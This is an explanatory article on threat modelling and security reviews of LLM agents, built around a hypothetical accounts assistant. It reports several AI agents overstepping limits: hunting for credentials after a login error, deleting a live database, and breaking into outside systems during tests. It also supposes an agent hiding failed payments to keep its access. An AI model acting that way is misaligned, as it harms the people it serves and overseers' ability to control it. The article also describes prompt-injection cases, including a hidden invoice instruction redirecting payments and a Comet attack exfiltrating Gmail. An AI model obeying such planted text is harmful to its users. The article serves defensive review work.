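# Security reviews of LLM applications: threat models, trust boundaries and human approval

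## What a security review of an LLM application examines

A security review of an LLM application is a structured search for ways the application could do harm, whether through an attack or a mistake. A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. An LLM application is software in which an LLM reads inputs and produces text or actions that the rest of the system uses. Examples include an assistant that summarises email and a coding tool that edits files and runs commands. Reviewers examine what could go wrong, which inputs and components should be trusted, and which actions should require a person's approval first.

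A security review of an LLM application examines the model and the software around it. In *LLM in the Middle*, a systematic review of 198 works on attacks and defences, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) define an LLM system as a set of software components that may include a user interface, databases and modules for processing input and output. They say a security assessment should cover the weaknesses of all these components. ChatGPT, for example, once leaked the names, email addresses and payment addresses of active users because of a fault in open-source software it depended on. Reviewers were finding ordinary software faults of this kind long before language models.

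### The parts of an LLM application

A model works from its context, which is all the text that the surrounding software passes to it at one time: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and the results of earlier actions. Many applications fill part of the context through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetching documents from a store for the model to use in its answer. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the usual mechanism. A retriever turns the question into a list of numbers, searches an index for passages with similar lists, and adds those passages to the end of the context.

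A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and ordinary software executes. To send an email, for instance, the model writes the name of a function, an address and a message, and the program around it reads the request and sends the email. A developer can make that program reject the request.

An agent is an LLM application that chooses and carries out a series of tool calls to reach a goal. In Dehghantanha's account, it plans, selects a tool, runs it, updates its record of the situation and repeats the cycle until it has met the goal, used up its budget or refused to continue. Whatever a tool returns goes back into the context and can influence the next step. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies, distinguishes agents from ordinary generative AI by their ability to plan and act without human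 intervention, and notes that they inherit the weaknesses of their underlying model. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools offered by outside servers.

### An accounts assistant

Suppose a company gives its accounts department an agent that can read a shared mailbox, search a store of contracts and invoices, send email and schedule supplier payments. A clerk asks it to deal with the week's invoices. The agent opens the new mail, looks up each supplier's contract to check the price, schedules the payments and emails the suppliers the payment dates.

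| Component | Data it handles | Credential the software holds |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window and agent software | Clerks' requests, the developer's instructions, logs | Key to the model provider's service |
| Language model at an outside provider | Whatever is in the context | None |
| Mailbox reader | Invoices, attachments, supplier correspondence | Token to read all mail in the shared mailbox |
| Retriever and document store | Contracts, agreed prices, past invoices, suppliers' bank details | Read key to the whole store |
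| Email sender | Outgoing messages and attachments | Token to send from the department's address |
| Payment scheduler, on the accounting vendor's MCP server | Payee, account number, amount, date | Token to create payments from the company's account |

The users are the clerks, their finance manager, and an administrator who maintains the connections and the developer's instructions. The tokens belong to the department, so the assistant reaches the same documents and bank account whichever clerk is asking. Suppliers have no login, but they write much of what the assistant reads, and anyone else who knows the mailbox address can also send it text.

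### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after Riley Goodside published a small demonstration. Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning to the request that the text might contain tricks. Developers were building products in the same way, by joining their instructions and a stranger's text into one string.

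In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. In most early cases, people attacked their own chatbot session, which limits the damage, but such attacks can still embarrass the operator. Willison describes a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that replied publicly to anyone who mentioned remote work. Users soon got it to post its own instructions and a threat to overthrow the president.

Indirect prompt injection arrives in content that the model reads on somebody else's behalf. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea and showed it working against Bing's chat assistant, which followed instructions on a web page even when a human visitor could not see them. They also listed email as a means of delivery, and foresaw attacks on personal assistants that read mail, have access to private data and can send messages. (The distinction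 blurs at one point: an attacker can also talk a user into pasting the malicious text.)

The accounts assistant fits that description closely. Suppose a stranger emails an invoice whose last page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to use a new account number for a regular supplier. When a clerk asks the assistant for the week's invoices, the hidden instruction enters the context along with the clerk's request. If the model follows it, the payment scheduler receives the stranger's account number under the company's credentials, even though the clerk has done nothing careless.

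### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers have seen a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. In Willison's example, a program builds a query by inserting whatever the visitor types as a username into a line of SQL. An attacker types a quotation mark, a semicolon and `drop table users`. The quotation mark and semicolon end the programmer's command early, the rest becomes a second command, and the database deletes the table.

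Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with a question mark where the username belongs and passes the username separately. The database then treats the username as a value to look up, whatever characters it contains, and never as part of the command.

In 2022, Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, with one parameter for instructions and another for data. One version of GPT-3 already accepted the two separately, but attacks placed in the data field still worked. By April 2023, he thought the idea would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the current architecture of language models.

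The fullest explanation of the reason is in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Programmers can keep commands and values apart in a database because the engine handles them separately. An LLM receives a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one from everything before it. If a recruiter tells the model to score a CV that contains a hidden line demanding an interview, the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the hidden line in the same form.

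Labels that mark text as the developer's or the user's offer limited protection, because an attacker can write labels too. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports on a security firm's tests of Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI assistant. The assistant often acted on web-page text that the testers had disguised as system instructions or as a message from the user.

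Developers can make prompt injection less likely to succeed by training models to prioritize the developer's instructions, marking data sections more clearly, or running a detector over incoming text. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but he distrusts any product that claims to stop them. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword endlessly. He writes in one place that it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated, and in another that it cannot be. The difference hardly matters for an application that is about to go live, but his argument supports only the weaker claim. Without a built-in separation between instructions and data, nobody can offer a guarantee today, though a later architecture might make one possible.

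David C also fears that a wave of breaches may follow like the one caused by SQL injection, which he says peaked around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few had protected themselves. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports a stronger warning from the agency, that the breaches would probably be on a larger scale than in that period.

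### The confused deputy

David C suggests that prompt injection may be better compared to a confused deputy, an older idea, than to SQL injection. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) takes the name from an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The operators let Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, write to a system directory so that it could keep a file of usage statistics there. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

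Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the operators and the user, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. He did not blame the code that wrote the debugging output, which had been correct until the compiler received its extra permission. Tymshare first added a way to switch between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and users can only give capabilities they already have.

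The accounts assistant also serves more than one party. It has the department's authority to make payments, and it reads text from people who don't have that authority. Hardy's compiler wrote its statistics in one piece of code and its debugging output in another, so an engineer could attach the right authority to each. An engineer can't make the same repair inside an LLM, because the clerk's request and the supplier's invoice go into one context and nothing in the resulting tool call reliably records whose words led to it. For this reason, David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

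Reviewers should estimate the damage from an injection as though the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools. They should give more weight to deterministic code that limits what the system can do than to attempts to keep malicious text out. David C favours the rule that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Some risk will remain, and somebody in the organisation has to accept it. If nobody can, he says, the task may not suit an LLM.

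### The stages of a review

*Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008) summarises the general method of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which starts with planning, moves to execution and ends with acting on the results. A review of an LLM application follows the same steps, with a good deal of diagramming and analysis before anyone attempts an attack.

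The review starts with scoping, in which the reviewers and the owner agree on goals, limits, timing and the systems that the tests may touch. Radack recommends testing on duplicates of live systems. This is close to essential for the accounts assistant, because a successful attack on the live version would pay out real money.

Next, the reviewers diagram the system. Trail of Bits divided Comet into two main zones, the user's machine and Perplexity's servers, and traced how the assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching its history carried data between them. A trust boundary is any place where data or control passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust.

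The reviewers use the diagram to work out the threats. Published catalogues of known attacks help, but in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, who test AI products at Microsoft, advise starting from the harm and working backwards. For the accounts assistant, one harm is a payment to the wrong account. The reviewers ask where the account number came from and trace it to the mailbox.

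The tests come after that. Trail of Bits tested Comet with several attacks that succeeded in sending a user's Gmail messages to an outside server when the user had asked only for a summary of a web page. One attack, which used a fake warning, contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. No one could have predicted this from a diagram, and a tester who had spelled everything correctly from the start might have concluded that the assistant could resist the attack. Radack distinguishes tests of this kind from examination, the reading of documents, settings and logs. Examination is better at catching weaknesses of policy and configuration. For example, a reviewer can see whether the assistant's payment token has an upper limit by reading its settings.

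The reviewers then record each weakness as a finding, with evidence, a severity rating and a proposed remedy. Radack wants them to identify root causes as well as individual faults, and Trail of Bits accordingly ended with general advice, such as giving an agent only the permissions its core function needs. Finally, the reviewers retest the repaired system by repeating their attacks. Radack's summary does not name this stage and ends with the demand that organisations carry out the recommended actions. The security lead at Perplexity, the client, says the company closed the gaps in Comet before launch, but Trail of Bits reports no retest in its own account.

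### Penetration tests, red teams and model evaluations

People use "security review" interchangeably with several related terms, including "penetration test". NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* describes assessors trying to defeat a system's security features, often by combining several weaknesses to gain more access than one weakness would allow. A review may include such a test, but the test alone shows what particular attackers managed in the time they had. It may not address whether every clerk should be able to search every contract.

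A red-team exercise has a wider scope. NIST defines it as a simulated attempt, under realistic conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. A red team trying to get the company's money might phone the finance manager instead of attacking the assistant. "AI red teaming" has a looser meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues use it for their tests of models and the products around them, in which they play both attackers and ordinary users who encounter a failure by accident.

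An evaluation of a model's safety usually measures how the model alone responds to a fixed set of prompts, many requesting illegal or hateful content. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that such benchmarks cover only the harms people have already thought of. They also note that the same model poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. A model could refuse every harmful request in such an evaluation and still pay the stranger in the accounts example, because a change of bank details looks routine.

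## Threat models: what is protected, and from what

A threat model describes what people want to protect in a system, from whom or what, and by which paths harm could come. A threat model for the accounts assistant might start by listing what the company wants to protect, which is the money in its account, its suppliers' bank details and the prices in its contracts. Harm could come from a stranger who knows the mailbox address, a dishonest supplier, a clerk who reads contracts out of curiosity, or the assistant itself when it gets something wrong. One path runs from an emailed invoice, through the model, to the payment scheduler. The reviewers should also write down their assumptions, such as that nobody has broken into the model provider, because their conclusions depend on them.

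A list of risks is more general than a threat model. It names things that often go wrong in a type of system, so the same list applies to the accounts assistant and a hospital chatbot. Moia and colleagues point out that researchers have published so many threats that it is hard to work out which ones apply to a particular design. They analyse threats by design choice, including where the prompts come from, which resources the model can reach and whether the model keeps learning. If the company disconnected the payment scheduler, the worst attack path would drop out of the assistant's threat model, but published lists of risks would not change.

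A risk score is a number or grade for one weakness that has already been found. It usually combines how likely the weakness is to cause harm with how bad the harm would be.

### Four questions and a diagram

Adam Shostack, who wrote the textbook *Threat Modeling* (2014), organises the work around four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? Reviewers answer the first by drawing a diagram, which they then search for things that can go wrong. For each problem, they decide whether to fix it, drop the feature behind it or accept the risk. Checking their work includes comparing the diagram with the running software.

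The two drift apart quickly. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, describe how it happens with agents. One developer adds a tool, another edits the instructions to improve performance, and someone else switches on a new memory store. Each change alters what the agent can do, and the threat model goes stale. They recommend scanning every proposed code change and reporting only the threats that it introduces. (They built a scanner that does this.)

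Reviewers usually draw a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of elements. External entities are people or systems outside the builders' control. Processes are running code, data stores hold information, and data flows are the arrows connecting the other three. Reviewers mark the trust boundaries that the arrows cross. AI Village's *Threat Modeling LLM Applications* starts with a level 0 diagram, which shows the whole application in a few shapes. A level 1 diagram breaks the application into its sub-processes.

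*Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) presents a level 1 diagram of an assistant that answers patients' and doctors' questions, with five external entities, seven processes, four data stores, 33 data flows and eight trust boundaries. The paper follows the common practice of treating every flow across a boundary as suspect and generally not analyzing components inside a boundary directly. This saves a lot of work, but reviewers who misplace a boundary may never examine the component that causes the problem.

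### STRIDE

STRIDE is a checklist for working out what can go wrong. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to the security firm Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*. The name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat:

- **Spoofing:** pretending to be someone or something else.
- **Tampering:** changing data or code without permission.
- **Repudiation:** denying an action when nobody can prove who did it.
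- **Information disclosure:** showing data to someone who should not see it.
- **Denial of service:** making a system unavailable or too slow to use.
- **Elevation of privilege:** doing something that one has no permission to do.

In the version called STRIDE-per-element, reviewers go through the diagram and consider only the threats that apply to each type of element. For an external entity, they consider spoofing and repudiation. For a data flow, they consider tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. They consider those three and repudiation for a data store, and all six threats for a process. The table below applies this method to four elements of the accounts assistant.

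| | Supplier (external entity) | Email text on its way to the model (data flow) | Document store (data store) | Agent software and its model (process) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger writes as a regular supplier | – | – | Someone uses a clerk's open session |
| Tampering | – | Someone adds hidden text to an invoice | Someone changes a supplier's stored bank details | Text in an invoice changes the account number that the model writes |
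| Repudiation | A supplier denies having asked for a change of account | – | Nobody can tell who edited a record | The payment log shows only the department's token, so nobody can tell which clerk asked |
| Information disclosure | – | Confidential invoices go to the outside model provider | A search returns contracts that the clerk has no reason to see | The assistant emails one supplier's prices to another |
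| Denial of service | – | Huge attachments fill the context | A flood of searches makes the store too slow to use | The agent repeats a failing step until its budget runs out |
| Elevation of privilege | – | – | – | A stranger without a login causes a payment from the company's account |

STRIDE has no separate category for prompt injection. Nagaraja and Bahsi classed it as tampering and found it twice in their analysis, once on the flow from the user to the web application and once at the model. They think the repetition is useful because different teams handle the remedies. Security engineers can filter the incoming text, while data scientists can train the model to reject bad prompts. The forged invoice also appears in several cells of the table, each with a different possible control. For example, the company could confirm changes of bank details by phone or put an upper limit on the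 payment token.

How reviewers draw the model affects which threats they consider. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew it as a process because it actively handles requests. If they had drawn it as a data store, they would have skipped spoofing and elevation of privilege. They ran the model on their own servers, and say they would have drawn an outside provider's service as an external entity, with spoofing and repudiation as the main concerns.

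The accounts assistant calls an outside provider. If its reviewers followed that advice literally, they would not ask about tampering or elevation of privilege at the model, which is where the hidden instruction takes effect. The table treats the agent software and the model as one process to avoid this omission. The provider's ownership of the computer affects confidentiality, but not what the company's software does with the model's output.

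### Catalogues of known threats

With STRIDE, reviewers have to think of the threats themselves. Catalogues list threats that others have already encountered or worked out, so reviewers can use them to check their own list for gaps.

The best known comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security weaknesses. OWASP (2026) says that its new Top 10 for LLM Applications, released in August, is based on expert contributions and thousands of real-world incidents. The ten entries, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives them, are:

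1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency
4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses (faults in the index that a retriever searches)
10. improper output handling (passing the model's output to other software unchecked)

Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure kept their places from 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth to third, unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth and misinformation from ninth to seventh. Unbounded consumption means letting people use the model without limit, which can run up large bills or shut other users out. Improper output handling fell from fifth to last.

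The article also reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop it, so fewer clean examples reach public databases. That's plausible, but the count would also be low if most injections went unnoticed or if experts had overrated the problem. The ranking combines recorded incidents with professional judgement, so reviewers shouldn't read it as the order of likelihood for their own application. Excessive agency's place in the ranking has firmer support. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement, says it is the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly.

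In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list of risks for agents as a companion to its list for LLM applications, crediting more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the entries. Several concern agents with tools and credentials, where an attacker may redirect the agent's goal, or the agent may misuse a legitimate tool or run unexpected code. Others arise when agents keep memories or work together, and include poisoned memory, forged messages between agents and errors that cascade from one system to the next. The list also includes human-agent trust exploitation, in which a polished explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful, and rogue agents, which act on their own account. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that none of these risks are theoretical, but they name an actual incident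 for only six of the ten.

MITRE ATLAS has a different purpose. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, so each entry describes something an attacker does. Testers can use it to plan an attack, and investigators can use it to describe one that has happened. Nagaraja and Bahsi compared ATLAS with an earlier OWASP list and found counterparts for seven of the ten entries. Insecure output handling, excessive agency and overreliance had none. This makes sense for a catalogue of attackers' methods, because giving an assistant too much power is something its own developers do, and relying on it too much is something its users do. (Both catalogues have changed since that comparison in October 2024.)

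MAESTRO comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where people and other agents use the system. Reviewers list the threats in each layer, then look for attacks that pass from one layer to another. The layers help reviewers remember parts that people forget, such as the logs, which may hold confidential text. But it is not always clear where a threat belongs. Huang lists tool misuse under the agent ecosystem, whereas Leath and Huang place tools partly in agent frameworks and partly in the layer above, deployment and infrastructure. A team using MAESTRO would have to settle this before comparing one review with another.

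The catalogues overlap enough that the hidden instruction in the invoice appears in all of them:

| Catalogue | What an entry describes | Main use in a review | Entries for the forged invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP list for LLM applications | A class of weakness in an application | Checking for common weaknesses | Prompt injection; excessive agency |
| OWASP list for agentic applications | A way in which agents and their tools cause harm | Checking agents that have tools, memory or other agents to talk to | Agent goal hijack; tool misuse |
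| MITRE ATLAS | A technique that an attacker uses | Planning tests and describing attacks | LLM prompt injection, indirect |
| MAESTRO | A threat at one layer of the system | Dividing up a large system | Agent goal manipulation; agent tool misuse |

A small team doesn't need to work through all four. For the accounts assistant, I expect the diagram, STRIDE and the two OWASP lists to cover most of the threats, and the testers to use ATLAS when they plan their attacks.

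### Four causes of a dangerous action

Most entries in these catalogues involve an attacker, but an agent can also do damage without one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode a model, instead of the user, decides whether to allow each of the agent's actions.

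- **Overeager help:** the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. The accounts assistant might pay a disputed invoice because the clerk had asked it to clear the backlog.
- **Honest mistake:** the agent misjudges what its action will affect. It might confuse two suppliers with similar names and pay the wrong one.
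- **Prompt injection:** planted text redirects the agent to an attacker's task, as in the forged invoice.
- **Misaligned model:** the agent pursues a goal of its own. It might hide failed payments from the finance manager so that nobody restricts its access.

An agent overreaches when it acts beyond what the user's task authorised, whether or not an attacker is involved. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases. In one, an agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In another, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else.

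It can be hard to tell the causes apart afterwards. The job with the similar name could be an honest mistake or overeager help, depending on whether the agent had any reason to doubt its guess. Anthropic attributes an attempt to alter a live database to overeagerness, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite the Replit incident, in which a coding agent deleted a customer's live database, as an example of a rogue agent. The cause makes little difference to stopping the action, and Anthropic says the defence in all four cases is to block it. The cause matters more for prevention, because a filter on incoming email might catch an injection but won't stop an agent from confusing two suppliers with similar names.

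Anthropic also wrote that it did not currently see misaligned models in practice, although it evaluates every release for misalignment. Starting in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own agents had broken into outside organisations' systems without authorisation during tests, with no outside attacker directing them. The agents were working on tasks that the laboratories had set, and overeagerness or confusion about the limits of the test could explain at least some of what they did, so the incidents don't prove that the models had goals of their own. But Anthropic's March remark described only what one company had seen by then, and it is no longer a good reason to leave serious, unprompted misbehaviour out of a threat model. Reviewers can plan for such behaviour without first establishing its cause.

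### Whether unpredictable behaviour defeats STRIDE

Several writers on agent security argue that STRIDE was made for a more predictable kind of software. Their argument has five steps:

1. In a STRIDE review, people list the threats to the components and flows on a diagram.
2. They can draw an accurate diagram only if they can trace where data goes, which requires code that behaves consistently.
3. An agent chooses its tool calls while it is running, and the text it reads can change its choice.
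4. Nobody can therefore know in advance which trust boundaries its data will cross.
5. A STRIDE review of an agent will therefore miss important threats.

SecureFlag's *Threat Modeling AI Across LLMs and Autonomous Agents* (2026) explains the need for consistent code most clearly. Leath and Huang make the point about choices at run time and conclude that an agent's trust boundaries are dynamic. Bishop Fox adds that an agent is hard to diagram because it can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. More broadly, Huang thinks STRIDE is a useful starting point but lacks categories for attacks on machine learning and handles autonomous behaviour poorly.

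A diagram is still usable when an agent's choices are unpredictable, because reviewers need to know which tools the agent can call, not which it will call, and the surrounding software determines that. The accounts assistant can read mail, search documents, send email and schedule payments, so the reviewers draw an arrow from the model to each of those tools and assume that any request could travel along it. They don't need to predict whether a particular invoice will fool the model. Security engineers already treat ordinary programs this way when they ask what an attacker could do after taking one over.

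Shostack + Associates' *PHANTOM-B Whitepaper* takes this view. It applies STRIDE to the whole system and holds that data-flow diagrams need no extension to include LLMs or MCP servers. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* is also consistent with this view, since it defines the weakness as whatever allows damaging actions after an unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, regardless of what caused that output.

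Leath and Huang's own example supports the reply more than it supports their argument. They scanned the code of an agent that could run shell commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, without running the agent, the scanner traced a path from the user's message to the model and then to all those tools, with no permission check along the way. The path could therefore be found in advance, even though nobody could have predicted when the agent would take it.

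The reply is less helpful when an agent's powers are very broad. If an agent can run any shell command, the diagram shows little more than that it can do whatever its account allows. An agent that discovers new tools through MCP can also gain powers after the reviewers have finished the diagram. Both are good reasons to restrict the agent or redraw the diagram, but until then, a list of everything the agent can do may be too long to use.

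STRIDE also tends to miss mistakes that an agent makes within its permissions. Suppose the assistant confuses the two similarly named suppliers and pays the wrong one. Nobody has impersonated anyone or altered any data, and the assistant had permission to make the payment, so none of STRIDE's six categories would naturally lead a reviewer to this case. Nagaraja and Bahsi exclude it because they leave overreliance out of scope and, for that purpose, treat the model's outputs as trustworthy. Reviewers can fill the gap by also asking, for every tool, what happens if the agent uses it exactly as its permissions allow but for the wrong thing.

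Even STRIDE's defenders supplement it. PHANTOM-B is a separate memory aid for LLM-specific threats, which reviewers use alongside STRIDE on the parts of the diagram that contain the model. Bishop Fox likewise expects people to end up using both STRIDE and MAESTRO, and recommends treating agents as potential insider threats. In practice, the two sides disagree less than they appear to. A STRIDE review can handle unpredictable behaviour if it covers everything the agent is able to do, rather than only what the designers intended, and if the reviewers also consider permitted actions that turn out to be wrong.

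### How many threats these methods find

The healthcare study shows that STRIDE can produce a detailed list of threats for an LLM application, but not how complete that list is. Nagaraja and Bahsi's diagram has 49 elements, and to save space they discuss one of each kind: the user, the flow from the user to the web application, one data store and the model. They did not have a second team analyse the same system, or compare their list with attacks on a working version. They also excluded poisoned training data because they assumed the model's supplier would deal with it under contract.

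Leath and Huang give more numbers, but they are reporting on their own product. Their scanner found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats in the example agent. They had no independent list of the agent's weaknesses, so nobody can tell whether the scanner found most of them or a small fraction. They also say that every agent with tool access they have scanned had critical findings. That may be true, but a warning that appears on every agent does little to help a developer choose the safer of two designs.

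At least one of the nine findings is questionable. The scanner rated it critical that the agent passed its OpenAI key from its configuration into the header of a request to an outside address. Programs normally identify themselves to OpenAI this way. Leath and Huang do not specify whose address it was, but the finding looks like a false alarm unless the address belonged to someone other than OpenAI.

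A proper measurement would need a system with weaknesses the experimenters already knew about, perhaps because they had planted them. Several teams could then review it with different methods, and the experimenters could count what each team found, missed and wrongly reported. A company can do a rough version with its own application by comparing the threats it listed before testing with what the testers find. If the testers get a payment out of the accounts assistant by a route not on the list, the reviewers should find out whether the diagram lacked an arrow or they had the arrow but didn't ask the right question about it.

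## Trust boundaries in applications that retrieve documents

The accounts assistant has several trust boundaries, where data or control passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. One is between the shared mailbox, where any stranger can send text, and the model's context. Another is between the contract store and the clerk who asks a question, because the store holds documents that some clerks have no reason to see. A diagram that shows both data flows can still mislead reviewers if it doesn't mark these boundaries.

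Practitioners define "trust boundary" in slightly different ways. The forum post *What's your definition of 'trust boundary'?* cites a survey in which 64% of respondents took it to mean a group of things that share a level of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes a way to mark off areas with different levels of trust, such as two processes on one computer. The definitions are compatible because the group is the area and the boundary is its edge.

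Adam Shostack is shortening "trust boundary" to "boundary" in the new edition of his textbook because some of his students got stuck on the meaning of "trust". In Shostack + Friends' *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, he observes that people use "boundary" for a location, for the policy that should apply there, and for the technical system that enforces the policy. Reviewers can ask about all three at every crossing. At the mailbox, the location is obvious and the policy might be that text from outside can never choose a payee, but reviewers will often find that nothing enforces that policy.

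The word "trust" in "trust boundary" is arguably worth keeping. Shostack + Friends' *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* reports Kim Wuyts's point that "trust" covers privacy, which "security" tends to leave out. A retrieval application needs both security and privacy, since it can rely on the wrong text and show text to the wrong person.

### Perimeters, permissions and labels of origin

A trust boundary can lie inside the network perimeter that separates a company's machines from the internet. For example, a supplier's invoice legitimately passes through the perimeter when the mail server accepts the message. It crosses a trust boundary later, when the agent software copies it into the model's context, even if every machine involved in that step is inside the perimeter.

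An access-control rule specifies who may read or change something. It can help enforce a trust boundary, but the assistant doesn't break one of these rules when it reads a malicious email, because its token gives it access to all mail in the shared mailbox.

An origin label records where a piece of text came from, for example "external sender". The label restricts how the text is used only if code acts on it, such as by keeping outside mail out of certain answers.

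### Why the context has no internal boundary

An attacker can imitate the markers that separate instructions from data in the context, and better markers are unlikely to be enough because of how language models process text. Most language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to move information from one position in the text to another. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sightline* that attention gives every input at least a little weight, and they prove that an input with very little weight can still decide the output. This means that the influence of a supplier's email doesn't reliably end at any point inside the model.

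Developers usually mark the parts of a context with role tags, which identify text as the system's, the user's or the model's own. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to recognise the tag around a piece of text. When every tag was removed from a conversation, the probes still recovered the roles from the style of the writing. When the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, including the model's reasoning and replies, style influenced the probes' classifications more than the tags did. The probes measure how a model represents text, which is only indirect evidence of how it behaves. But the results fit Trail of Bits' experience with Comet, where disguising web-page text as system instructions often worked.

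Some markers are harder to imitate. Microsoft (2025) describes a technique called Spotlighting, in which the software puts a random delimiter around outside text, inserts a special character between all its words, or encodes it in a form such as base64. The developer instructs the model not to obey anything in text marked this way. Microsoft classes the technique as a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to succeed but, unlike a deterministic defence, does not guarantee that a particular attack will fail. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly considers delimiters and role labels in general to be useful engineering but not a "hard security boundary".

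*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) compares the two kinds of defence in one system. Its text-level defence stopped 94% of injected instructions in a fixed set of attacks and did somewhat worse once the attackers adapted to it. A separate boundary protected the authority to act, and it blocked all 12 attempts to authorise an action. Twelve attempts are weak evidence alone, but the paper also offers a proof that the boundary holds. The injections that succeeded changed only the task or the format, for instance by making the model write a haiku. But an attacker who can turn an answer into a haiku may also be able to change an account number in it.

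Reviewers should therefore draw the boundary around the whole context and examine what enters and what leaves.

### The least trusted input and the most secret one

Once several inputs share a context, any of them may have influenced any part of the output. Whoever wrote the least trusted input may have determined what the output says, so the output deserves no more trust than that input. The output may also repeat or reveal anything in the context, so it needs as much protection as the most secret input. If $T$ is the trust level of a text, $S$ is its secrecy level and the context holds inputs $x_1$ to $x_n$, then:

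$$T(\text{output}) = \min\big(T(x_1), \dots, T(x_n)\big)$$

$$S(\text{output}) = \max\big(S(x_1), \dots, S(x_n)\big)$$

Suppose a clerk asks the accounts assistant whether this week's invoice from a printing company matches the price in the contract. A text's trust level is 0 if anyone outside the company could have written it, 1 if any clerk could, and 2 if only the finance manager or administrator could. Its secrecy level is 0 if anyone may read it, 1 if any employee may, and 2 if only the accounts department may.

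| Input | Trust | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | 2 | 1 |
| Clerk's question | 1 | 1 |
| Contract from the document store | 2 | 2 |
| Invoice from the mailbox | 0 | 1 |
| **Output** | **min(2, 1, 2, 0) = 0** | **max(1, 1, 2, 1) = 2** |

The assistant answers that the price matches. One of its four inputs came from outside the company, so the answer deserves only as much trust as an email from a stranger, and nobody outside the accounts department should see it. The clerk can read it and compare the two figures, but the software should not make a payment based on it or send it to anyone else. An output with low trust and high secrecy is the most dangerous kind, because an outsider may have chosen the wording of a text that contains the company's secrets.

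A single scale of secrecy is sometimes too crude. For example, a company's contracts with two rival printers are equally secret, but each printer may read only its own, while the accounts department may read both. Reviewers can instead list who may read each input and allow only the people on every list to read the output. Only the accounts department could then read an answer based on both contracts.

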